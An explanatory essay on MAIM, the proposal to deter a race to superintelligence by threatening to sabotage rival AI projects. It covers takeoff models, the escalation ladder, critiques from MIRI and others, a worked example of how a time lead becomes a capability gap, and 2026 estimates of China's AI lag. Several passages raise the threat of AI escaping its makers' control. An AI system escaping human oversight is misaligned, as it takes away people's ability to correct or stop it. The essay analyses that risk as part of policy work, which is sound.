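# Deterring a Race to Superintelligence by Sabotage, and What It Assumes About AI Leads

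## Background: AI leads, fast takeoff and deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which great powers threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that races toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced it in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

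The proposal concerns situations like one in which two countries' best AI projects have stayed roughly level for years, until one project hands most of its research to its own AI systems and its progress speeds up. Analysts in the other country pick up hints of this, such as new power contracts, a sudden drop in published research, and an intercepted email about a model that nobody outside has seen. Their government now has to judge whether the rival is pulling ahead, whether the lead will grow large enough to threaten the country, and whether there is still time to act. It could lose its last chance to stop the rival if it waits, but attacking would mean striking a nuclear-armed state on the basis of a forecast about software.

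### Takeoff and leads

The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, but it can only play chess. A superintelligence would have a comparable margin over people in weapons design, code-breaking, persuasion and AI research. It would have no exact arrival date. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country that reached superintelligence a week before its rival would not automatically become supreme, because supremacy depends on how far its AI outperforms the rival's.

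Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a summary for a reading group, gives the lengths as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. The debate over sabotage mostly concerns moderate takeoffs, because a takeoff of a few days would leave a rival no time to respond, and one of several decades might never give anybody a commanding lead.

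Bostrom based his expectation of a fast takeoff on the equation dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") and R is its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). At first people supply nearly all the effort. Past a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so every gain in I also raises O. In one of his examples, people supply a constant effort c and R is inversely proportional to I, which gives dI/dt = cI, and intelligence doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, the system's own effort is added and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The curve reaches infinity at 18 months, which is physically impossible, and Bostrom offered it only as an illustration.

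Grace did not think the argument held. Her main doubt was about the period before the crossover, when Bostrom's argument needs progress to stay rapid even though AI is not yet doing most of the work. She gave the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvements come 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak would take a very long time to produce runaway growth. If Google's products did nearly all of its staff's work, a 10% improvement in them would speed up the company's work by almost 10%, and Google would have reached the crossover. The strength of the feedback in AI research therefore depends heavily on how much of that research AI can do.

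Intelligence recursion is the extreme case, in which AI research and development is fully autonomous and many AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human involvement. Engineers who use AI to write their code don't meet this definition, however much faster they work.

A time lead is the number of calendar months the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American time lead was 49 months. Bostrom estimated that time leads in six such races between the superpowers ranged from one to 60 months. The capability gap, which is how much more able the leader's AI is at a given moment, can widen while the time lead stays the same.

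The largest gap that worries strategists is a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could not effectively resist. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. The technology needed to meet that standard changes over time, since one that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Meeting it may also require much more than the power to destroy. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and still could not dictate terms to Moscow. A country that could find and disable all of its rivals' missiles, including those on submarines, before any were launched would come much closer to meeting the standard.

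### Deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an act by attaching harmful consequences to it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety non-profit, uses Taiwan to illustrate the terms. The United States wants to keep China from invading the island. Its red line, the act that will trigger a response, is the start of a large-scale attack. The United States keeps its intentions ambiguous, so the line is implicit, but China can tell roughly where it is. The threatened response includes military intervention and severe economic penalties.

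Drawing on the political scientist Michael Mazarr, MIRI lists the conditions for such a threat to work. The other side must be unable to carry out the unwanted act without crossing the red line. The deterring state must be able to explain beforehand where the line is and detect when it is crossed. It also needs the means to carry out its threat and the will to accept the consequences. The penalty must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side's leaders must respond to potential losses and gains, though they need not be perfectly rational.

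Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Arming an ally is the classic example, because an invader who expects stiff resistance has less reason to invade. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act. Under a threat of economic sanctions, for example, an aggressor could win the war and still end up worse off. Sabotaging an AI project is mainly denial because it targets the project itself, while a threat against ports or banks would be punishment. Strategists often regard credible denial as more stable and less likely to escalate, but MIRI points out that it may not deter a determined state unless failure is almost certain.

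In the literature on MAIM, a "maiming attack" is any act meant to disable or set back a rival's AI project, from covert interference to a missile strike. Nearly all such acts would be preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from growing stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon. A pre-emptive attack responds to an imminent attack, for instance by destroying missiles while the enemy is fuelling them. Preventive attacks are much harder to justify, both under international law and to other countries, because they respond to a threat that is only predicted.

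Nuclear deterrence, the model that the name MAIM echoes, works by retaliation. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built forces that a surprise attack could not wholly destroy, with submarines at sea, missiles in hardened silos and bombers on alert. An attacker could flatten most of the other side's bases and still lose its own cities to the weapons that survived. Striking first therefore gained neither side anything, even when it had more warheads, and neither needed to know exactly what the other's laboratories were doing. In principle the victim could even absorb the blow, confirm what had happened and then answer. (In practice both governments worried enough about their surviving forces to keep missiles ready for launch on warning, and there were some frightening false alarms.)

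Unlike retaliation, sabotage has to take effect before the leader gains a decisive advantage, because afterwards the follower may have nothing left to threaten with. Delaney doubts that the follower would be so helpless. He argues that its military can keep nuclear command systems off every outside network, and that even an exotic attack, such as miniature drones that block missile launch mechanisms, would probably miss some missiles, leaving potentially dozens of warheads to retaliate with. If he is right, a country that lost the AI race could still protect its survival through nuclear deterrence, and would have less reason to bomb data centres.

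### The idea before 2025

The idea of runaway machine progress is sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people could, since designing machines is intellectual work. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, with ultraintelligent machines designing all later machines. Good held that humanity's survival depended on building the first one early, but he was not thinking about a race between states.

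Bostrom's book argued that if takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had begun, and it might then be able to dictate the future. If takeoff lasted decades, many projects would go through it at the same time. The book also discusses sabotage, but whereas MAIM has rivals sabotaging the leader, Bostrom suggested that a leader who was far enough ahead might sabotage its competitors' attempts to catch up.

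In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, described the "rival AI deployment problem" faced by a state that is behind in the race. The state has convincing evidence, with a probability above 75%, that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears the consequences. It can acquiesce, negotiate an agreement on how the rival will use the AI, or threaten coercion. Belfield's example of coercion was the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which included sanctions, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed some of Iran's centrifuges, and Israeli threats of air strikes. He thought that sabotage would delay a determined state without stopping it, and that any coercion could escalate by accident. An agreement seemed to him the least bad choice, though he was unsure that states could verify one.

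He also pointed out that states sometimes tolerate a rival's new weapons, as the United States did while the Soviet Union was building the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb. For the sake of the analysis, he assumed that the follower knows how far the rival's programme has come. That is a strong assumption, given that the speed of the Soviet atomic project surprised American officials in the 1940s, and in the late 1950s they believed the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did.

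Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, brought the idea of threatening force to a wide audience. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and said that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Over the next two days he explained that he was not proposing the first use of nuclear weapons. An alliance should strike such a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and should announce this policy well in advance, because he thought both world wars began through unclear triggers for military force. Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who built it, so the ban he wanted to enforce with air strikes would also bind the countries carrying them out. MAIM is motivated by the same fear of an AI that escapes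 control, and also by the fear that a rival might build superintelligence, keep control of it and use it to dominate.

That second fear had already persuaded some Americans to race. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that China was still in the race. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accepted much of this view of the stakes, but thought a bid for monopoly would provoke rivals instead of leaving them behind.

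### The rivals and their companies

In most of this literature, the rivals are the United States and China, usually with the United States ahead, but the logic does not depend on these roles. Delaney notes that one could swap the two countries or replace China with Russia, and that Russia may have more reason to resort to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

He also treats each country as a single decision-maker, and admits that this fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions about what to build and how fast. An American company that automates its research may only be trying to beat another American company, but Beijing could see it as a national bid for dominance. If China then threatened Washington, it would be threatening a government that does not run the projects and may not know how far along they are. MIRI adds that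 officials may let companies keep working toward superintelligence because they fear that any interference would ruin the country's chance of winning.

A state-run project would remove some of this confusion, but it would also give a saboteur a more obvious target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the United States could set up and secure one. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, lab executives and former government hackers. Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role anyway if China begins to sabotage American projects, so he defends the single-actor model as a reasonable simplification. But a deterrent has to work before the first attack, when the companies may still be making most of the decisions.

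## The argument that rivals would sabotage a race to superintelligence

A threat of sabotage works best if nobody ever has to carry it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think such a threat could keep any state from trying to win the race, and that AI projects are already vulnerable enough for it to work. Their reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. If one state alone has superintelligence, its rivals' survival is at risk, whether or not that state keeps control of the system. This depends largely on the size of the lead.
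2. Governments understand the danger, or will by the time it matters.
3. They can see a bid for superintelligence coming. This depends on visibility.
4. They can disable the project before it succeeds. This depends on response time.
5. A state cannot protect its project against such attacks quickly or cheaply enough.
6. A state will therefore expect its bid to fail, and will not make one.

### Why a lead would threaten rivals

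Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could "rupture the balance of power", and much of that danger comes from the speed of invention. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that superhuman AI scientists might quickly produce advances such as missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. They think the greater advantage would be the ability to keep producing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else. A state with that ability might eventually undermine nuclear deterrence.

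Rivals would also have no way to hold the winner to a promise. Delaney considers whether the United States could bind itself in advance, perhaps by building its AI to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and to block attempts to create a successor without that rule. He suspects that the United States would not accept such strict limits. Without them, China could not be sure that the United States would hold back. Delaney notes that it might do so even if it could defeat China, because a confrontation could divert resources from a booming economy or expose American cities to a few surviving warheads.

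The lead is supposed to come from an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks gave rough numbers for this in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He guessed that OpenAI had about 200 researchers. An AI that was good at AI research could run as 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed, which is nominally the labour of ten million people. The paper itself uses a much smaller "tenfold speedup", which would still fit ten years of progress into one.

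Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that a large capability gap has to open. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of the paper, commenting under their article, agreed that states confident of staying close would have less reason to attack each other, but worried that if progress accelerates, "a small time gap in AI development may still translate to" a large gap in capability.

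An AI that escaped its makers' control would endanger everybody, however close the race was. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a recursion would alarm even the leader's allies, because people would oversee so little of it. Fear of losing control therefore gives the follower a reason to attack even when the lead is small. But the same fear should make the leader stop voluntarily, so a government that races anyway has presumably accepted the risk. A follower that bombed a rival's project on these grounds while running a similar one at home would struggle to justify the attack.

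### Seeing a bid and stopping it

Governments must believe this argument before they will act on it. In March 2025 Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later, and that China was probably not yet paying attention to the idea. He expected decision-makers to eventually accept what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", the view that AI is very powerful and could automate much work within the decade. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies need little persuading, since it is their job to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low.

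Delaney thinks misjudgement is a particular risk in China because a larger share of influential people there doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If those people are wrong, Beijing could follow every American project closely without realising that it might produce superintelligence. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to be nearly powerless if the United States succeeds unilaterally.

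Hendrycks is more confident that rivals would be able to see a race to superintelligence. He told Frazier and colleagues that nobody could run a secret Manhattan Project today, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers vanished. He also thought a capable intelligence service could read the leading American companies' internal messages. Hendrycks and colleagues still want inspections, so that states "need not rely on espionage alone" when they decide whether to attack. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand these inspections.

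MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a working threat to get the inspections. Jason Ross Arnold also thinks reliable observation is harder than the paper acknowledges (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

Hendrycks and colleagues write that states seeking a monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". Competitors could do this only if the recursion were slow enough to interrupt. Hendrycks has said that a recursion would probably take months and be "discernible and disruptable", and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. A rival could not use all of that time, because it could respond only after getting a warning it trusts.

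Hendrycks and Khoja point out weaknesses in AI projects that a rival could exploit. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a state could not easily put them underground. AI companies' security is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from the race. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down.

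### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe responses available to a state. It starts with espionage, which does no damage by itself. The next steps are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities. The top step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI, where MIRI notes that the threat changes from denial to punishment. Delaney extends the ladder as far as nuclear detonations, though he thinks each step up is much less likely than the one below.

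Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down, lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough, and shows that the attacker is serious. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if talks have failed to settle what each side will tolerate, early, limited attacks can signal to a rival that it has gone too far. A rival that carried on despite these attacks, refused to negotiate and fortified its project would have revealed its intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps", a phrase that leaves much unspecified.

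Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks, and they propose several measures to make attacks rarer and less destructive. One is to build data centres far from cities. If a data centre shares its power supply with a city, an attack meant for the AI project will also hit homes and hospitals. Hendrycks compares this measure to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the later Cold War idea of aiming missiles at military bases instead of populations. He wants a clear separation between disabling AI projects and killing people, and thinks good enough cyber capabilities would make physical strikes largely unnecessary.

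States should also explain their escalation ladders to each other and tie their threats to concrete security interests, so that a rival can tell an ordinary AI product from a project that might provoke an attack. Inspections could support this. AI systems could help inspect data centres, and technical checks could confirm where chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no treaty, while a more stable one would include verification and enforcement. They think wary governments would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations, and they see the threat of sabotage as a way to get there. The arrangement only has to hold for some years, until states can move to one they can verify.

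### Why the paper opposes fortification

The remaining measure is the oddest, since it asks states to leave their most valuable projects open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues call security that could keep out a superpower "implausible". In the podcast, Hendrycks said much of the difficulty lies with people. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies, and he thought Beijing could put pressure on them through their families at home. Dismissing them would badly damage the companies, and requiring security clearances for everyone or moving the work to a sealed desert site would drive away many of the other researchers. Even then, a foreign intelligence service might get into the phones of a few key decision-makers. He expected building such security to take many years.

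He also thought that success would make the world less stable, because a rival that can't see into a project may assume the worst. His precedent was the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly reconnaissance aircraft over their territory. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to MAIM, adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. When computer security is poor, a frightened rival can try sabotage before resorting to missiles.

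Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5", the standard meant to withstand the most capable states. The paper's defender went further and suggested that a state could threaten to attack any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. The defender also counted stealing a model as a form of maiming attack, because it narrows the capability gap. But theft puts a dangerous system in more hands, so a state that kept its security weak for the sake of stability would have to care a lot about who else might steal its models.

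### MIRI's "Threat of Sabotage" regime

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which countries keep AI capabilities low by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. They regard MAIM as a version of this regime, which they think may come about by default, without any agreement. They say it can work only if the main projects are secure enough to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the AI, but not so secure that governments can't watch each other's progress and sabotage it.

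It isn't obvious that any level of security does both. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a forum post, reports that cybersecurity startups have broken into frontier companies within hours. One of them, Hacktron, took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. Getting into staff accounts falls far short of stealing a model, but if a startup can do that much, the companies may not yet meet even the lower limit. Better AI hacking tools would also bring what small groups can steal closer to what states can, narrowing the gap between the two limits.

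Barnett and Scher think that the regime's stability depends on how well states can see each other's progress, how well they can sabotage it, and the breakout time, meaning how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. States have to detect and stop a dangerous project within the breakout time. They could gain a margin by improving monitoring or by lengthening the breakout time. To lengthen it, countries could scrap data centres and chip factories, much as they scrapped existing warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But once an AI can automate AI research, a country might break out very quickly even with little hardware, and states might then have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher admit that this would be difficult to verify.

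Barnett and Scher rate the sabotage regime's risk of war as high, its risks of losing control of AI and of locking in a bad political order as medium, and its risk of misuse as low. They rate a national project in which the United States races for control as worse, with high risks of everything except misuse. These ratings are judgements, but they show how MIRI's priorities differ from those of Hendrycks and colleagues. Barnett and Scher point out that even if the United States and China each gave up trying to dominate the other, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. They would prefer an international system for halting dangerous AI development, and are interested in sabotage partly as a route to one.

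### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and check whether sabotage of AI projects has them. In their view it lacks four, and the other three are uncertain.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | The position with AI | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly calls for a response | Missing |
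| The defender can see missiles coming | A state may hide its project, and rivals may misjudge even an open one | Missing |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI attackers could imitate another country's methods | Missing |
| Enough weapons survive a first strike to hit back | Nobody knows what defences a future AI attack could break | Uncertain |
| Retaliation almost certainly gets through | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild or move its project | Uncertain |
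| Warheads do not launch themselves | Advanced AI may escape human control | Uncertain |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Missing |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Under MAIM, they say, a state threatens to pre-empt rather than retaliate, by disrupting a project it sees as an imminent danger. They compare this to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. (Many such attacks would usually be called preventive rather than pre-emptive.) A saboteur therefore doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. They also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can tell who was responsible.

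The paper's advocates caused some of the confusion. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME op-ed that presented the paper to the public, they wrote that the United States must make clear that destabilising projects "will provoke retaliation".

The reply deals well with the worry about surviving a first strike, but it makes poor visibility and unreliable sabotage more serious problems, because a state that overlooks a rival's recursion may get no second chance to stop it. Attribution also still matters somewhat, because the escalation ladder depends on the victim understanding what happened. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, its engineers may blame a bug, in which case their government will receive no warning.

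Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer on red lines. They say the paper does offer one, the start of an intelligence recursion, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. Laws forbid "unreasonable" conduct without defining it, and people still adjust their behaviour. Delaney gives the example of Russian drones near NATO countries. Those countries have not announced exactly what would make them shoot a drone down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. In both examples, though, the other side can recognise the act when it happens. A recursion may begin as slightly more automation than the month before, and a government could keep adding a little more without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to respond.

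A state that sabotages a rival also risks retaliation, and the rival may have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of such a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja mention similar statements by American generals as proof that vague threats can deter, since nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if such threats deter attacks on the grid, they may also deter attacks on data centres.

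Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could exploit this by committing itself to massive retaliation, hardening its projects and concealing their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination on red lines and escalation. The paper's defender calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and accepts that it is plausible, though destabilising.

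### A forecast or a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney also complain that they can't tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues are predicting that states will behave this way or recommending it. The paper's defender conceded that it could have been clearer and said it does both. The prediction is that states can already cripple each other's large AI projects and will want to do so if the gap grows large or they fear a loss of control. The paper also recommends that states keep their projects vulnerable even when technology makes it possible to protect or hide them.

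Delaney has since estimated the probability of the prediction for the case of an American lead. He combines the 70% chance that China will expect to be nearly powerless with a 60% chance that its attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. As he says, the figures are personal estimates and aren't independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. The 25% is also for a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion, because it includes cases where actual attacks cause the six-month delay, and in those cases the threat would have failed to deter.

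Hendrycks and Khoja now also defend a weaker conclusion, that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. They were responding to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who had objected that a government has little reason to give up its project under threat, because giving it up would leave it about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. They still believe that in practice no state would race whatever the consequences. But if MAIM only slows a determined state, its rivals might face the same danger a few months later.

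Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question, and Delaney thinks reasonable people will disagree about it. Someone who believes superintelligence is nearly impossible to make safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who fears nuclear winter most would want to avoid any policy that could lead to strikes between nuclear powers. The answer also depends on how much better or worse one thinks a future dominated by the United States would be than one shared with China.

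### Whether states see AI training as hostile

Wildeford and Delaney's simplest doubt about MAIM is that it would require governments to start treating a large training run as something close to an act of war. Companies train AI models openly and sell the results, and most people regard this as legitimate business, while firing missiles at a data centre would be outrageous. Governments would also need to be very sure of their reasons, because AI might not turn out to be a winner-takes-all weapon.

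Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once security officials grasp the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also reject the charge from Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They think that phrase describes the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state threatening to stop it is defending itself. Other governments would have to share that judgement to see an attack as self-defence, and the attacker would be asking them to accept it based on a forecast.

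There are some signs that governments are starting to see rivals' AI as a threat. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, notes that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But the minister may only want better defences at home, and need not believe that the United States is about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. In April 2025, MIRI asked why, if states think as the paper supposes, nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Perhaps no project had come close enough to superintelligence to frighten governments into acting, or perhaps they saw a rival's AI companies mainly as competitors to catch up with.

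## How a lead in months becomes a gap in capability and power

Whether a government should fear a rival's AI companies or just try to catch up with them depends on what kind of lead those companies have. A time lead of a few months threatens rivals in the way MAIM assumes only if it opens a large capability gap and that gap becomes a power gap. The power gap is how much more the leading state can force on other states or refuse them.

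If AI progress speeds up, the capability gap between two projects could grow even while the lead in months stays the same. Similarly, two cars driving one minute apart have 500 metres between them at 30 km/h and two kilometres at 120 km/h.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI in two countries improves at the same ordinary pace and the follower is L months behind the leader. We can measure capability in months of progress at that pace, with zero as the level at which AI can do all AI research by itself. When the leader reaches zero, it starts an intelligence recursion and progresses s times as fast as before. The follower continues at the old pace, reaches zero L months after the leader, and starts its own recursion with the same speedup.

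After t months of recursion, the leader's level is st. The follower's level is t − L until its own recursion starts, so the gap is st − (t − L), or L + (s − 1)t. The gap reaches sL at t = L, when the follower's recursion starts, and stays there. The table shows the result for a six-month time lead and the tenfold speedup mentioned in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

| Months since the leader's recursion began | Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability gap (months of ordinary progress) | Time lead (calendar months) |
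|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | −5 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 | 6 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| 9 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 6 |

The time lead stays at six months. The leader reaches level 30 in month three, and the follower reaches it in month nine. But the capability gap more than doubles in the first month, and by month six it equals five years of ordinary progress. Once both recursions are running, the gap is the time lead multiplied by the pace. With a tenfold recursion, the follower would have to be within 18 days of the leader to keep the gap from exceeding six months of ordinary progress.

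A real recursion would probably build up as AI took over more of the work, so the gap would open more slowly at first than in this example. The follower's recursion might also be slower than the leader's. If a shortage of chips held it to a fivefold speedup, the follower would need 12 months, not six, to reach the level the leader reached in month six, and the time lead would keep growing. Theft could instead shrink the lead. A follower that stole the leader's original research AI one month after the recursion began, and could run it just as well, would be only a month behind, and the gap would settle at 10 months.

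The example also puts no limit on how much progress the recursion can yield. If it yielded 30 months' worth and then fell back to the ordinary pace, the gap would peak at 33 months, stay there until the follower began its own recursion, and shrink to six months by month nine. The leader would have only a few months to exploit its advantage. Months of ordinary progress are also a crude unit, because five years' worth might produce an AI that can find submarines or one that is mainly better at mathematics.

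### Two readings of a six-month lead

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that a large gap would open because China's lag was short and because AI had so far advanced at a "digestible pace", which suggested that it might never make a sudden jump. In the worked example, a short lag keeps the gap small only if the pace stays ordinary. A six-month lead then remains a six-month gap, but if the pace rises tenfold, the same lead becomes a gap of five years' progress at the ordinary pace.

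Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country with recursive AI might leap to superintelligence from a lead of months, so they disagree with Wildeford and Delaney more about s than about L. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay warned that a small time gap could become a large capability gap, and therefore considered any attempt at a recursion a "bid for dominance".

To show that companies expect a large speedup, Hendrycks and Khoja quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on doing a decade's research "in a year, or a month". Those speeds correspond to s = 10 and s = 120. With a six-month lead, the capability gap would be five years of ordinary progress at s = 10 and 60 years at s = 120. Sixty years is hard to take literally, since slow experiments or a shortage of chips would probably limit the speedup, but nobody knows where between 1 and 120 the true value of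 s lies.

They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A durable advantage requires more than a recursion. In the worked example, the follower is always six months from reaching the leader's current level, so the advantage lasts only if the leader's recursion is faster or the leader uses its brief superiority to hold the follower back. Patell and Guest (2026) say in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a small American lead might compound into a much larger one.

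Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect no substantial time gap between the major powers. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they argue that a leader would have too little time to reshape the international order. They add that a leader would be less inclined to gamble on its lead if it couldn't tell how long the lead would last. The point about uncertainty seems sound, but a short lead is less reassuring than they suggest, because if AI speeds up AI research tenfold, even a one-month lead is worth ten months of progress at the earlier pace.

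AI progress has already sped up once. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, found that progress at the frontier became 90% faster in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If a follower had stayed seven months behind throughout, the capability gap would have nearly doubled, which is still far less than a tenfold increase.

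### How far behind China is now

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models about two to eight months behind the best American ones. But they measure different things, and some compare models anyone can download with models companies keep to themselves, rather than comparing the two countries.

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Because that average covers several years, it is slow to reflect recent changes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests individual models, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in spring 2026. DeepSeek V4 was then the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.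 Two of them were held out, so developers couldn't have trained their models on the questions.

Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and executives had been reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, but Kimi K3 immediately beat leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the best Chinese model in the most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

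Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days between two events. The first is the release of a publicly available proprietary model that matches the open model's score on the Progress Index, a measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The second is the day anyone can download the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

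The release date matters a lot when lags are this short. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported at the time that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. Counting from that day, China took only 52 days to match the American score. Raschka's method also doesn't really measure gaps between countries, since it put the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December.

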